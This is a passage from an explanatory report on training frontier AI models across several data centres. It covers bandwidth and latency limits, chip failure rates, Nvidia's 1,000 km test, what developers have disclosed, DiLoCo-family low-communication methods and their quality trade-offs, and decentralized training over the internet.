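|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 s | 217 ms | 5 days |
| Batch of 63 million tokens | 0.27 s | 217 ms | 80 days |
| Same small batch, 48 Pbit/s links | 0.27 s | 49 ms | 18 days |
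| Same small batch, unlimited bandwidth | 0.27 s | 25 ms | 9 days |
| 1 Pbit/s links | 4.75 s | 1.2 s | 25 days |
| 0.4 Pbit/s links | 4.75 s | 2.9 s | 61 days |
| Dense model with 4 trillion parameters | 4.75 s | 35 ms | Under 1 day |

With DeepSeek-V3's batch size, the run needs over 17 times as many exchanges, which together take almost as long as the computing. Extra bandwidth reduces the loss, but not below 9%, because the signal still has to travel 4,800 km. To keep the loss within 5%, the batch must be at least about 1 billion tokens at 6 Pbit/s, and at least about 115 million however high the bandwidth.

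Li and colleagues put the critical batch size of recent large models at tens of millions of tokens. This is consistent with Epoch AI's figure, since those models trained on much less data. By the square-root rule, a batch of 63 million tokens would suit a dataset of about 7 trillion. But the example works only if the rule still holds for a dataset some 300 times larger.

Bandwidth is a more manageable problem, at least on land. In 2024 Patel and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect 5 Pbit/s between campuses in one region and 1 Pbit/s between regions. Meta's "backend aggregation" network, which joins adjacent data centres, now provides 16 to 48 Pbit/s per pair of regions, according to Techstrong.it. Undersea cables carry much less. MAREA, a transatlantic cable, has a total capacity of 0.2 Pbit/s, so exchanging the 72-trillion-parameter gradient once would take almost 6 seconds, longer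 than the computing takes.

Patel and colleagues also expected propagation delay to be the main limit in the long run, because most of the cost of a fibre route is permits and digging, and adding fibres to the same trench is cheap. They considered the 43-millisecond round trip across the United States hard to overcome for standard synchronous training. In Epoch AI's example, though, 43 milliseconds is less than 1% of a step. Transmission takes eight times as long as propagation, and the two become equal only at 48 Pbit/s.

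The dense model in the last row does the same amount of arithmetic per token but has only one-eighteenth as many parameters to synchronise.

### Lost packets and failed chips

Real networks also lose data. Epoch AI allows for about one retransmission per exchange, adding roughly 1 millisecond, based on the rate at which fibre corrupts individual bits, but packets also go missing for other reasons, such as congestion. Li and colleagues cite loss rates of 0.1% to 10% for geographically distributed systems in general, with the slowest 1% of packets taking 10 to 100 times as long as the median. A dedicated network should do much better. But in Li and colleagues' simulation, even 0.02% loss slowed data parallelism noticeably at a delay of 1 millisecond per link, which is about the average delay between neighbouring sites in Epoch AI's ring.

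Hardware failures are a bigger problem for the example. Epoch AI assumes that developers have already solved coordination inside each site. At the per-chip failure rate that Salpekar and colleagues estimated for Meta's cluster, 3.7 million GPUs would have a failure about every 30 seconds. Even if each failure stalled the run for only 3 minutes, as Meta achieved with partial restarts, the cluster would have no time to train, so hardware or recovery software would have to improve greatly.

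A single 10 GW campus would have the same problem, and several sites may cope with it slightly better. In Meta's method, a failed group of GPUs can drop out while the others continue. When it returns, it fetches the current model from another group and contributes a gradient of zero for the step it missed. After the exchange at the end of that step, it has the same model as the others. In tests on 256 GPUs, this had no significant effect on the quality of the finished model. The same approach could let a whole site drop out and rejoin, although nobody seems to have tested that on a large run.

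### Nvidia's test over 1,000 km

In 2025 Nvidia reported training Nemotron-4 340B, a language model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs in a Chicago data centre, and then on the same number split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The split run reached over 96% of the single-site speed, and utilisation fell only from 51% to 49%. A signal took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip between the sites, about twice as long as it would over 1,000 km of straight fibre, so the cable route was probably much longer than the direct distance.

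In Nvidia's version of hierarchical aggregation, every GPU takes part in the long-distance exchange, not just one leader per group. Each GPU combines the local total for its share of the model with the total from its counterpart in the other city. The software splits these transfers into chunks and sends them while the GPUs compute. Each data centre also keeps its own full set of optimisation statistics, so the sites never have to exchange them.

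This is strong evidence that a delay of 21 milliseconds doesn't prevent synchronous training, but much weaker evidence about bandwidth at larger scales. Nvidia gives neither the batch size nor the link's capacity, both of which matter a lot. At 16 bits per value, the model's gradient is 5.4 terabits (trillions of bits), so sending it at 1 terabit per second would take more than 5 seconds. The cluster also had fewer than a thousandth of the GPUs in Epoch AI's example. A smaller cluster takes longer to process a given batch, which leaves more time to exchange gradients while it computes.

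### What have developers disclosed?

Several developers have trained a model in more than one data centre, but they rarely say how far apart the data centres were.

| Developer | Run or network | Distance | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 1 Ultra | Undisclosed | Completed run |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI | Completed run |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | Undisclosed | Completed run |
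| Meta | Llama 4 | Buildings in one region | Completed run with network measurements |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B | About 1,000 km | Completed test with measured speed |
| Microsoft | AI WAN | Wisconsin to Atlanta | Working network, no named model |
| Anthropic | Reported plans from 2024 | Undisclosed | No known run |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | None | None | No known run |

Google's technical report on the first Gemini models describes synchronous training within and across data centres. Each group of 4,096 TPUs held a copy of the model, and data parallelism linked the groups. In 2024, according to Patel and colleagues, Google's software could divide a synchronous run among several campuses in a region less than 100 km across. It isn't clear how many sites Gemini 1 used, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* (2025) points out. Epoch AI suspects Gemini 2.5 was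 trained in two to four buildings, possibly all on Google's campus in New Albany, Ohio.

OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters for GPT-4.5. A paper it co-wrote on the power demand of training mentions jobs that fill multiple data centres on the same grid. One American grid covers most of the eastern half of the country, so those sites could be far apart. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told Transformer that Microsoft and OpenAI seemed to have worked out how to train across data centres, citing more than $10 billion in deals between Microsoft and fibre companies. The deals show serious intent, but they don't show that any particular model was trained this way.

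Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Anthropic, too, was already carrying out plans to train on several campuses. Neither Anthropic nor xAI appears to have described a multi-campus training run since. There also seems to be no public account of where any of the four companies trained its newest models, so some of those models may well have been trained across linked sites.

Microsoft has announced the most ambitious network, which it calls the AI WAN. Its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* (2025) describes a dedicated fibre network between the company's Fairwater sites. Microsoft had deployed 120,000 miles (193,000 km) of fibre for it, some new and some repurposed. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said that developers would need to train across regions and that others hadn't faced this problem yet because they were working at a smaller scale. Wisconsin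 and Atlanta are roughly as far apart as Nvidia's two data centres, so the delay alone should be manageable.

The network may not have enough bandwidth. At a conference in 2025, Microsoft executive Scott Guthrie said it could carry up to 400 terabits per second (the 0.4 Pbit/s in the table of variations above). Microsoft says the sites will support models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. At that capacity, exchanging the gradients of a 100-trillion-parameter model would take 4 seconds, so Microsoft would need very long steps, near-complete overlap between the exchange and computation, or a much faster network. It may have expanded the network since the conference.

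Microsoft describes the sites as working together on a single job, but it doesn't name a model they trained in step or give a training speed. The network would be useful even without such a run because, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), it lets the company assign fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation to whichever sites have room.

Li and colleagues write that power limits compel Meta to expand to other regions, which may be more than 200 km apart, and that the company will have to reconsider its current setup for those distances.

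### Is frontier training bound to one site?

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) argues that distant data centres cannot share a frontier training run, whatever the bandwidth between them. Cruzes says the scale-up network tolerates delays of microseconds to a few milliseconds. If the limit is 1 millisecond for a round trip, the cluster has to fit within a radius of about 50 km. He concludes that frontier training is "inherently site-bound", and that a region unable to build such a cluster cannot host it.

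The premise is correct for tensor parallelism, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a training run can contain many scale-up networks. Each site can keep tensor and expert parallelism within its own buildings and exchange only gradients with the others, once per step. Cruzes doesn't consider this arrangement. Nvidia's test used it with a round trip 21 times as long as his limit, and training slowed by less than 4%. Several sites can fit even within his radius, as Google's three campuses around Omaha do.

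A weaker version of the claim holds, because with data parallelism between sites, each site needs enough closely connected chips to hold a full copy of the model. The parameters of Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model take up 144 terabytes at 2 bytes each, and training typically needs 4 to 10 times that much memory. Microsoft says each of its 72-GPU racks has just over 14 terabytes of pooled memory, so one copy would need about 40 to 100 racks, or 8 to 20 MW at Epoch AI's power figure. This counts only memory, and a practical site would be larger. But this minimum is only about a hundredth of a gigawatt, so the need to keep a copy of the model together doesn't explain why developers build such large campuses.

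### Why do developers still prefer one large campus?

Epoch AI expects companies to get as much power as they can at one site and to split a training run across several only when they have no better option. Long links add points of failure and make it harder to save progress, schedule work and keep the sites synchronised. A developer with many sites also has to handle permits and regulations, find skilled workers and materials in each place, and get permission to lay fibre across state lines.

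A single campus is also a safer choice if training methods change, because it can run any method that works across distant sites as well as those that don't. Current trends, such as the growing use of reinforcement learning and synthetic data, favour distributed training. But if a new method needed constant communication among all the chips, the owner of 23 smaller campuses could not adopt it across them, while the owner of one large campus could.

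Power remains the main argument for spreading a training run over several sites. In 2025 Epoch AI predicted that single sites would reach up to about a gigawatt, and that runs exceeding 10 GW would be spread over several sites. Single sites have already passed a gigawatt, and developers plan to keep enlarging them. Epoch AI lists projected capacities of 2 million H100e for Google DeepMind's Goodnight site in October 2027 and 3.7 million for Meta's Hyperion at the start of 2028.

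More efficient chips also postpone the need to split training across sites. With its 2025 hardware, the 10 GW cluster in the example has the peak speed of about 9.3 million H100s. At the computing power per watt that Epoch AI projects for the Stargate site in New Mexico in late 2028, the same speed would need about 3.2 GW of IT power. That is less than twice the New Mexico site's planned capacity, so two such campuses could match the peak speed of all 23 in the example.

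## Can sites train one model while exchanging data only rarely?

Sites can train one model while exchanging data only every few dozen or few hundred steps. In tests with up to about 10 billion parameters, the results were usually close to those of synchronous training. The main methods belong to the DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication") family, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites periodically merge their changes. This cuts the traffic between sites by a factor of 100 or more, and in newer versions a site can fail without stopping the others. The main drawback is a small loss of quality, which grows with the number of sites. Nobody appears to have published a test at the scale of a frontier model.

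### One round of DiLoCo

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, described the original method. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. All *M* sites start with the same parameters, *θ*, and each has its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy for *H* steps without contacting the others. It uses AdamW, the usual optimisation algorithm for language models, and can divide the work among its own chips in any of the ways described earlier. Site *m* ends up with parameters *θₘ*.
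3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. The difference, Δ*ₘ* = *θ* − *θₘ*, is known as the outer gradient.
4. The sites average their outer gradients in an all-reduce: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ*ₘ* + … + Δ<sub>*M*</sub>)/*M*.
5. A second algorithm, the outer optimiser, uses Δ to update *θ*, and every site starts the next round from the result.

The simplest outer optimiser subtracts Δ from *θ*, which gives the plain average of the sites' parameters. DiLoCo uses Nesterov momentum instead, which also keeps a running total, *v*, of past outer gradients:

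*v* ← *μv* + Δ

*θ* ← *θ* − *η*(Δ + *μv*)

Here *μ* sets how slowly old outer gradients fade, and *η* is the outer learning rate. Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The outer gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08, so plain averaging would give 0.92. With *μ* = 0.9 and *η* = 0.4, the first round moves the parameter only to about 0.94. But if the average stayed at 0.08, the change per round would grow from 0.06 to 0.32. Momentum therefore speeds up changes that persist across rounds, while changes that keep reversing mostly cancel out. Douillard and colleagues also tried plain averaging and Adam, another common optimiser, for the outer step, and both did much worse.

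The main experiment used eight workers and a model with 150 million parameters. After 24,000 ordinary training steps, the workers trained for 64,000 more, exchanging updates every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Data parallelism with the same amount of computation and data reached 15.30 and required 500 times as much communication. Using the same amount of computation for eight times as many sequential updates reached 14.72 but would take eight times as long.

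The basic idea is much older than DiLoCo. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) recounts that researchers were already occasionally averaging the parameters of separately trained copies of a model in 2010. Local SGD applies this to the basic training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, by letting each worker take several steps between averages. Federated averaging does the same across many consumer devices, such as phones, so private data can stay on them. A later framework, FedOpt, treated the averaged change in parameters as a gradient for an outer optimiser. DiLoCo adapted this to language models, with AdamW inside each site, Nesterov momentum between sites and much longer intervals between exchanges. Most earlier studies had exchanged updates at least every 20 steps.

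### Fragments, overlap and 4-bit updates

The original method reduces total traffic, but the sites still send the whole update at once while their chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) changed this in three ways.

Sites can split the model into fragments of three layers each and exchange one fragment at a time. Each fragment is exchanged every *H* training steps, on a staggered schedule. With two fragments and *H* = 100, sites might exchange one at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. A 24-layer model has eight fragments, so peak traffic is an eighth of what it would be if sites exchanged the whole model at once.

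The sites also keep training while a fragment is in transit. By the time the averaged fragment arrives, each site's own version has changed, so the site mixes the two, for example in equal parts. In tests on a model with 500 million parameters, delays of up to 10 steps raised the loss (the error in predicting text) by less than 0.2%. The researchers recommend a delay of at most 5 steps, because longer delays save little extra time.

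Finally, the sites round each number in the outer gradient to 4 bits before sending it, using one bit for the sign and three for an exponent. They still add up the results at 32 bits. This rounding had no noticeable effect on quality, but leaving out some of the values made the model clearly worse.

With all three changes and *H* = 100, two replicas trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens. They exchanged 11 terabytes, about 400 times less than the 4,418 terabytes for data parallelism. The DiLoCo model and the data-parallel model both had a loss of 2.45. The DiLoCo model scored slightly higher on two of three benchmarks and 2.3 percentage points lower on the third.

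DiLoCo needs 66% more memory than data parallelism because each site stores the last shared parameters and the outer momentum, as well as the current parameters and the inner optimiser's statistics. If the sites synchronise the model in fragments, the accelerators need to hold only a small part of the extra data at a time, and the rest can stay in the servers' ordinary memory. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the overhead on the accelerators would then be about 2%.

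### How much bandwidth does this save?

For example, two sites might train a model with 100 billion parameters and take 5 seconds per step. At 16 bits per value, a full update would be 1.6 terabits.

| What each site sends | Size of a full update | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per value, every step | 1.6 terabits | 320 Gbit/s |
| 16 bits per value, every 100 steps | 1.6 terabits | 3.2 Gbit/s |
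| 4 bits per value, every 100 steps | 0.4 terabits | 0.8 Gbit/s |

These averages are only enough if the transfers are spread out. With the original DiLoCo, a 3.2 Gbit/s link would take 500 seconds to send the update, as long as the 100 computing steps take, so the chips would be idle half the time. Streaming DiLoCo would split a 108-layer model into 36 fragments, and each site would send 11 gigabits every 14 seconds. If each fragment has to arrive within one 5-second step, the link needs about 2.2 Gbit/s. In simulations by Douillard and colleagues, Streaming DiLoCo similarly needed 1 to 5 Gbit/s to keep the chips busy 95% of the time, while data parallelism needed about 300 Gbit/s for a model of this size.

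Distance hardly matters at these intervals. Sending data through 20,000 km of fibre, halfway around the Earth, adds 0.1 seconds in each direction, which is a fiftieth of the time a step takes.

The savings would be just as large for Epoch AI's hypothetical 10 GW run on 23 sites. Exchanging that model's 72 trillion parameters every 100 steps, at 4 bits each, would require an average of about 0.6 terabits per second. Epoch AI assumed links 10,000 times as fast. Even the transatlantic cable MAREA could carry over 300 times as much, though it is too slow for an exchange at every step. But no published DiLoCo test has used a model close to that size.

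### Why do failures matter so much?

Reducing traffic between sites doesn't by itself make training more reliable. In the original and streaming versions of DiLoCo, the sites still wait for each other at every exchange, so one failed site can stop the rest.

If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds (31.5 million seconds in a year divided by 1.2 million). Google uses this rate of one failure per chip per year in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, April 2026) and calls it aggressive. It is about three times the rate in Meta's cluster, where one failure every 18 minutes among 100,000 GPUs works out to one per GPU every 3.4 years. At Meta's rate, 1.2 million chips would still have a failure every 90 seconds.

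Google already uses "elastic" data parallelism, which removes the group of chips affected by a failure and continues training on the others. But the whole cluster has to pause while the software reconfigures it, and again when the repaired chips return. With a failure every 26 seconds, even short pauses take up much of the training time.

### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

Decoupled DiLoCo divides the cluster into independent groups of chips, called learners, which never wait for each other. A separate program, the syncer, merges their updates on ordinary processors. It works as follows:

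1. Each learner trains its own copy of the model on its own data. After every step, it reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since each fragment was last updated.
2. When a fragment is due for an exchange, the syncer waits until a minimum number of learners have reported. This minimum is the quorum, and in most of Google's tests it was a single learner.
3. If there is time to spare, the syncer waits a little longer so that more learners can take part. This is the grace window.
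4. The syncer collects the fragment from the learners that reported, merges their changes and applies the outer optimiser.
5. It sends the new fragment to all learners, which replace their own version whenever it arrives.

The tests used 24 fragments and *H* = 24, so one fragment was due at every step, and each exchange could take up to two steps. The time available for the grace window is

slack = 2 × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to exchange the fragment)

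The slack is 5 seconds if each step takes 5 seconds, reaching the quorum takes 1 second and the exchange takes 4 seconds. The syncer uses only part of this slack and leaves the rest as a safety margin.

A learner's weight is the number of tokens it has processed multiplied by the number of tokens per step, so learners that have done more work count for more. A learner that took half as many steps as the others, with batches of the usual size, gets half the weight. If chip failures halved a learner's batch size but it took the usual number of steps, it gets a quarter of the weight, because it processed half as many tokens and its gradients were noisier.

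After a long failure, a learner copies the current model and optimiser statistics from a healthy one, while the others continue to train.

### What did Google's tests find?

The first table gives simulated goodput for different cluster sizes, assuming that each chip fails once a year.

| Chips | Time between failures | Ordinary data parallelism | Elastic data parallelism | 8 learners | 16 learners |
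|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 3.5 minutes | 72% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 300,000 | 105 seconds | 57% | 80% | 96% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 53 seconds | 38% | 69% | 94% | 96% |
| 1.2 million | 26 seconds | 27% | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 13 seconds | 18% | 40% | 80% | 86% |

At 1.2 million chips, eight learners reach a goodput of 88%, compared with 58% for elastic data parallelism, so they do about 1.5 times as much useful work in the same time. Each failure affects only one learner, so a cluster with eight learners has about the same goodput as a synchronous cluster an eighth of its size. Dividing a cluster into learners would help even if they were all on one campus.

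Decoupled DiLoCo simulated the failures and cluster sizes in the table. It used on the order of a thousand chips and shrank the training batches to match the simulated failures. It also assumed that reconfiguring the cluster takes tens of seconds, whereas Meta's partial restarts took 3 minutes. The percentages are therefore less certain than the advantage of smaller groups.

To test quality, the team trained models with up to 9 billion parameters and compared their average scores on seven text benchmarks and seven vision benchmarks. All the Decoupled DiLoCo runs below used eight learners.

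| Model and training data | Simulated failures | Data parallelism: text / vision | Decoupled DiLoCo: text / vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5B, 1 trillion tokens | None | 70.1 / 58.7 | 69.8 / 58.8 |
| 5B, 1 trillion tokens | As with 1.2 million chips | 69.7 / 59.4 | 69.8 / 58.6 |
| 5B, 72 billion tokens | None | 62.5 / 49.3 | 62.8 / 47.2 |
| 9B, 141 billion tokens | None | 67.8 / 56.2 | 68.0 / 55.3 |

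The team concludes that the two methods perform equally well. The results support this for text, but in the shorter runs Decoupled DiLoCo was slightly worse at vision, scoring lower on all seven vision benchmarks with the 5B model and on six of seven with the 9B model. Longer training seems to close the gap. With a 2B model, Decoupled DiLoCo did slightly worse on both averages after 26 billion tokens of training, but slightly better on both after 1.3 trillion.

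Because learners can join and leave during a run, a developer can also use capacity that is free for only part of the day. The team tested this with a 2B model that had four permanent learners and extra ones for half of the training computation. Doubling the number of learners during those periods cut training time by 25%, and quadrupling it cut the time by 38%. Both savings are nearly as large as the extra chips could provide in theory. With data parallelism, training took 2% longer with double the capacity and 20% less time with four times as much, because sending the model to the new chips and exchanging gradients with them over slow links took time.

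Another test trained a model with 2 billion parameters on two types of Google's TPU chips, with four learners on each type. The slowest learners were 18% slower than the fastest, and the team added further random differences in speed.

| Quorum | Grace window | Goodput | Text average | Vision average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 8 learners | Off | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| 1 learner | Off | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
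| 1 learner | On | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without a grace window, the syncer often merged an update from just one learner, and quality fell sharply. Adding the window made the model about as good as when all eight learners waited for each other, while the learners stayed busy. A developer could therefore keep using older chips alongside new ones in a single run.

The team also tested real training speed over long distances, with a 12B model and eight learners in four parts of the United States. Training was about as fast as with all the learners in one data centre, while data parallelism over the same links was more than 10 times slower. The team calls this comparison somewhat contrived because it hadn't reserved extra bandwidth, which a developer would do for a large synchronous run.

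### Why does quality fall with more sites and longer intervals?

Between exchanges, the copies of the model drift apart. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues give a limit for this in a simplified setting where plain gradient descent serves as both the inner and the outer optimiser. The average squared distance between two copies is at most

2*γ*²*σ*²*H*

where *γ* is the inner learning rate and *σ*² measures the random variation in the gradients. The limit grows in proportion to the interval *H*. It also grows with the number of sites if they share a batch of fixed size, because each site then has fewer tokens per step and noisier gradients.

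Drift makes the merged update less useful. Decoupled DiLoCo reports that the outer gradients of different learners are almost perpendicular. Averaging *M* perpendicular gradients of equal length gives an update only 1/√*M* as long as each one, so the merged update is about 35% as long with eight learners and 25% as long with sixteen. The method therefore averages lengths and directions separately for most of the model, which keeps the update at full length. With sixteen learners, this raised a 2B model's average text score from 52.7 to 54.5 and its average vision score from 28.2 to 33.6.

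*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measures how the effect of infrequent communication on loss depends on model size. The researchers trained models of many sizes with *H* = 30 and tuned each method carefully. The percentages show the change in loss compared with data parallelism on the same amount of data, so a positive number means a worse model.

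| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 1.3 billion | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty shrinks as models grow. Charles and colleagues used these results to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, and DiLoCo beat data parallelism on both, as they had predicted.

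However, DiLoCo's advantage comes partly from its outer optimiser. DiLoCo beats data parallelism at every model size even with a single replica, when there is no other replica to exchange updates with. Splitting the 2.4-billion-parameter run among eight replicas raises the loss by 1.5% compared with single-replica DiLoCo.

Small increases in loss can also take a lot of computing to offset. In the same experiments, going from 1.3 to 2.4 billion parameters took about 3.4 times as much computing and lowered the loss by 5.4%. At that rate, offsetting a 1.1% increase in loss takes roughly a quarter more computing. That may be worthwhile to avoid the 58% goodput in Google's simulation of 1.2 million chips, but at 150,000 chips eight learners raise goodput only from 88% to 98%.

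In the original DiLoCo experiments, by contrast, quality mostly improved with more replicas, but each additional replica also added computing power and data. Charles and colleagues kept the total fixed, which makes their comparison more useful to a developer deciding how to divide a given number of chips.

Studies differ on how much the interval between exchanges matters. In Douillard and colleagues' 2023 experiments, exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) tested much shorter intervals on a model with 134 million parameters. DiLoCo's loss was about 2.96 at intervals of 10 to 30 steps and rose to 3.02 at 75 steps. It was also higher at 5 steps (3.03), possibly because the other settings stayed the same throughout.

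DiLoCo is also harder to tune. Besides the usual settings, a developer has to choose the interval between synchronisations, the number of replicas, the outer learning rate and the outer momentum. Charles and colleagues tried five outer learning rates for each of four replica counts, as well as different batch sizes and inner learning rates. The best outer settings change little with model size, so developers can find them on small models, but they usually have to adjust them when the number of replicas changes.

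### Do the models get worse after fine-tuning?

A model can have a good loss after pre-training and still be hard to turn into a useful assistant. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, using nanochat, a small open-source program for training a chatbot from start to finish. They trained a model with about 550 million parameters on eight GPUs, each acting as a separate worker, and the workers exchanged data every 100 steps during pre-training.

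Pre-training was stable, but the model did badly after fine-tuning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 24.7%, compared with 33.0% for the model trained with data parallelism. Guessing would give 25%. On a combined measure of chat abilities, it scored 0.016, compared with 0.119. Switching to data parallelism after pre-training didn't help. The researchers think the copies developed incompatible internal representations that later training couldn't repair.

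This result is a serious warning, but it may not apply to DiLoCo in general. The nanochat run's pre-training loss was already 0.15 to 0.20 higher than with data parallelism. Charles and colleagues found a gap of only 0.045 for the same model size and number of replicas, though they used different data and synchronised every 30 steps. The nanochat run may have been poorly tuned, or its synchronisation interval may have been too long for such a small model.

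When the Decoupled DiLoCo team fine-tuned its 5B models, none of the scores collapsed as they did in the nanochat test. The Decoupled DiLoCo model trained without simulated failures scored lower than the data-parallel model on a difficult version of MMLU (18.6 against 21.4) but much higher on school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8). The two scored about the same on programming and multilingual questions. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since the model trained with simulated failures scored only 28.7 in mathematics.

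### Newer variants

Several newer methods try to reduce the time sites still spend waiting for exchanges. In LACCO, each site keeps two versions of the model and trains them in turn. While it trains one, the update for the other is in transit, so the sites have a full round of computing to complete each exchange. Kopyshevskiy and colleagues tested LACCO on a 500-million-parameter model with four workers. A round took 54 seconds on 0.5 Gbit/s links, compared with 101 for DiLoCo, and 53 seconds on 5 Gbit/s links, compared with 57. The final loss was almost the same, at 2.561 for LACCO and 2.557 for DiLoCo. Long intervals between exchanges raised LACCO's loss more than DiLoCo's. With a smaller model and 75 steps between exchanges, LACCO's loss was 3.10 and DiLoCo's was 3.02.

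Factored Gossip DiLoCo does not require the copies of the model to match exactly. The workers average their parameters in the background, and random pairs can also exchange their latest updates directly. If a connection fails, the copies differ slightly more, but the round continues. In tests with up to about a billion parameters, training progress was comparable to DiLoCo's and the chips spent much less time waiting.

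*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) presents IsoLoCo, a method for merging the updates from separately trained copies of a model. DiLoCo averages these updates, a step that resembles model merging, in which developers combine several fine-tuned versions of one model. In both cases the updates can conflict, especially with more copies or longer separate training. IsoLoCo breaks each layer's merged update down into independent directions and gives them all the same strength, so that a few strong ones don't dominate. It beat DiLoCo in tests with up to 128 workers and models of at most 1 billion parameters, and its lead grew with the number of workers.

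Nedelkoski, Acker and colleagues (2025) compress the updates further in *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization*, sending only the strongest components of each worker's momentum and keeping the rest for later rounds. With two workers and a small language model, this reduced traffic from 94 GB to 6.7 GB and raised perplexity only from 35.35 to 35.48. With four workers, the saving was smaller and perplexity was 6% higher than DiLoCo's.

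Simple rounding of updates seems to work only down to about 4 bits. Decoupled DiLoCo reports that on a 2B model, 4-bit updates raised the loss by 0.09% compared with 16-bit ones, but 2-bit updates raised it by 32% and 1-bit updates by 83%.

### Do the sites need error-free links?

Long-distance optical links normally deliver practically error-free data 99.999% of the time. In *A Link Budget for Learning* (November 2026), Reddy asks whether DiLoCo needs such good links. He simulated four sites that send their updates to a central hub over 1,000 km of fibre.

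On a small test problem, 5 bits per value were enough to keep the increase in loss below 1%, and a site could miss 2% of the rounds with little harm. Sending 5 bits instead of 16 tripled the number of values each wavelength of light could carry. Designing the link for 98% availability instead of 99.999% added only another 6%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from compression, which Streaming DiLoCo already uses, so there is little reason to build less reliable links for training.

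Errors in scale factors and accumulated rounding errors both did serious damage. In the compressed format, each block of 32 values shares a scale factor, so an error in it distorts the whole block. In a 70-million-parameter language model, an error rate of one in a million in the scale-factor bits was enough to make training fail. Rounding errors can build up if the hub keeps an exact model while the sites apply rounded updates. With 4-bit updates, the loss was 1.8% higher than on an ideal link after 40 rounds and 86% higher after 640. The problem disappeared when the hub applied the same rounded updates as the sites.

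The study is too small to set requirements for real networks, and all its links were simulated. The figures of 5 bits and 2% come from a network with 22,000 parameters. Reddy trained the 70-million-parameter model only once, for about 340 rounds. It did well even with 1 bit per value, but it was still early in training, and on the small problem the 1-bit format failed later in training.

### Why does Meta avoid methods like DiLoCo?

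Li and colleagues consider only methods that leave training mathematically unchanged. This excludes DiLoCo, because its sites compute gradients on copies of the model that have diverged.

The restriction makes changes much easier to test. If engineers move pipeline parallelism to a different level of the network, the model should learn the same things as before, so they only need to measure the time per step. With DiLoCo, they also have to check whether the finished model is as good. The vision scores and the nanochat results show that a problem may appear only in certain skills or after fine-tuning. For a frontier model, a fair comparison could require a second full training run. The evidence from smaller models is encouraging, but the Google studies compared quality only for models with up to 10 billion parameters. Independent participants trained the 72-billion-parameter Covenant-72B over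 the internet with a DiLoCo variant, but even that model is far smaller than those the largest clusters can train.

Meta also has less to gain from DiLoCo now, because its neighbouring buildings can already exchange gradients at every step. DiLoCo would become more attractive if Meta had to train across regions with slower links, or if failures took up much more of its clusters' time.

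## Can many separate owners train one model over the internet?

Many separate owners can train one model over the internet, but so far they have only trained models well behind the frontier. The largest completed run seems to be Covenant-72B, announced in March 2026, which took about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Grok 4, the largest known run of 2025, took about a thousand times as much. The main limit seems to be how many chips such projects can attract, not the connections between the chips.

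### What changes without a common owner?

Home internet connections typically upload about 60 megabits per second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). At that speed, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) with ordinary data parallelism would take about 8 days per exchange of updates and about 5,000 years in total. Projects reduce this time by exchanging updates rarely, as in DiLoCo, or by compressing them, and often do both.

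Memory limits who can join. With data parallelism, every participant has to hold a full copy of the model, so participants in Covenant-72B were expected to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs each. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz estimates that these rent for about $50 an hour and argues that almost nobody can join at that price. His company, Macrocosmos, uses pipeline parallelism instead, so each participant holds only a few layers and needs only one GPU. This creates far more traffic, because activations have to cross the internet for every piece of the batch.

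Machines also join and leave during training. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, trained a model called Pluralis-8B over 40 days. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. A new machine's weights are usually out of date by the time they finish downloading, so it spends 400 steps only receiving averaged weights, then 100 steps processing data before its own weights count toward the average. The software sends more work to faster machines and skips any that don't respond. In smaller tests, training got worse only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging.

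Strangers may also send faulty, copied or malicious updates, and many expect payment.

### What have these projects trained?

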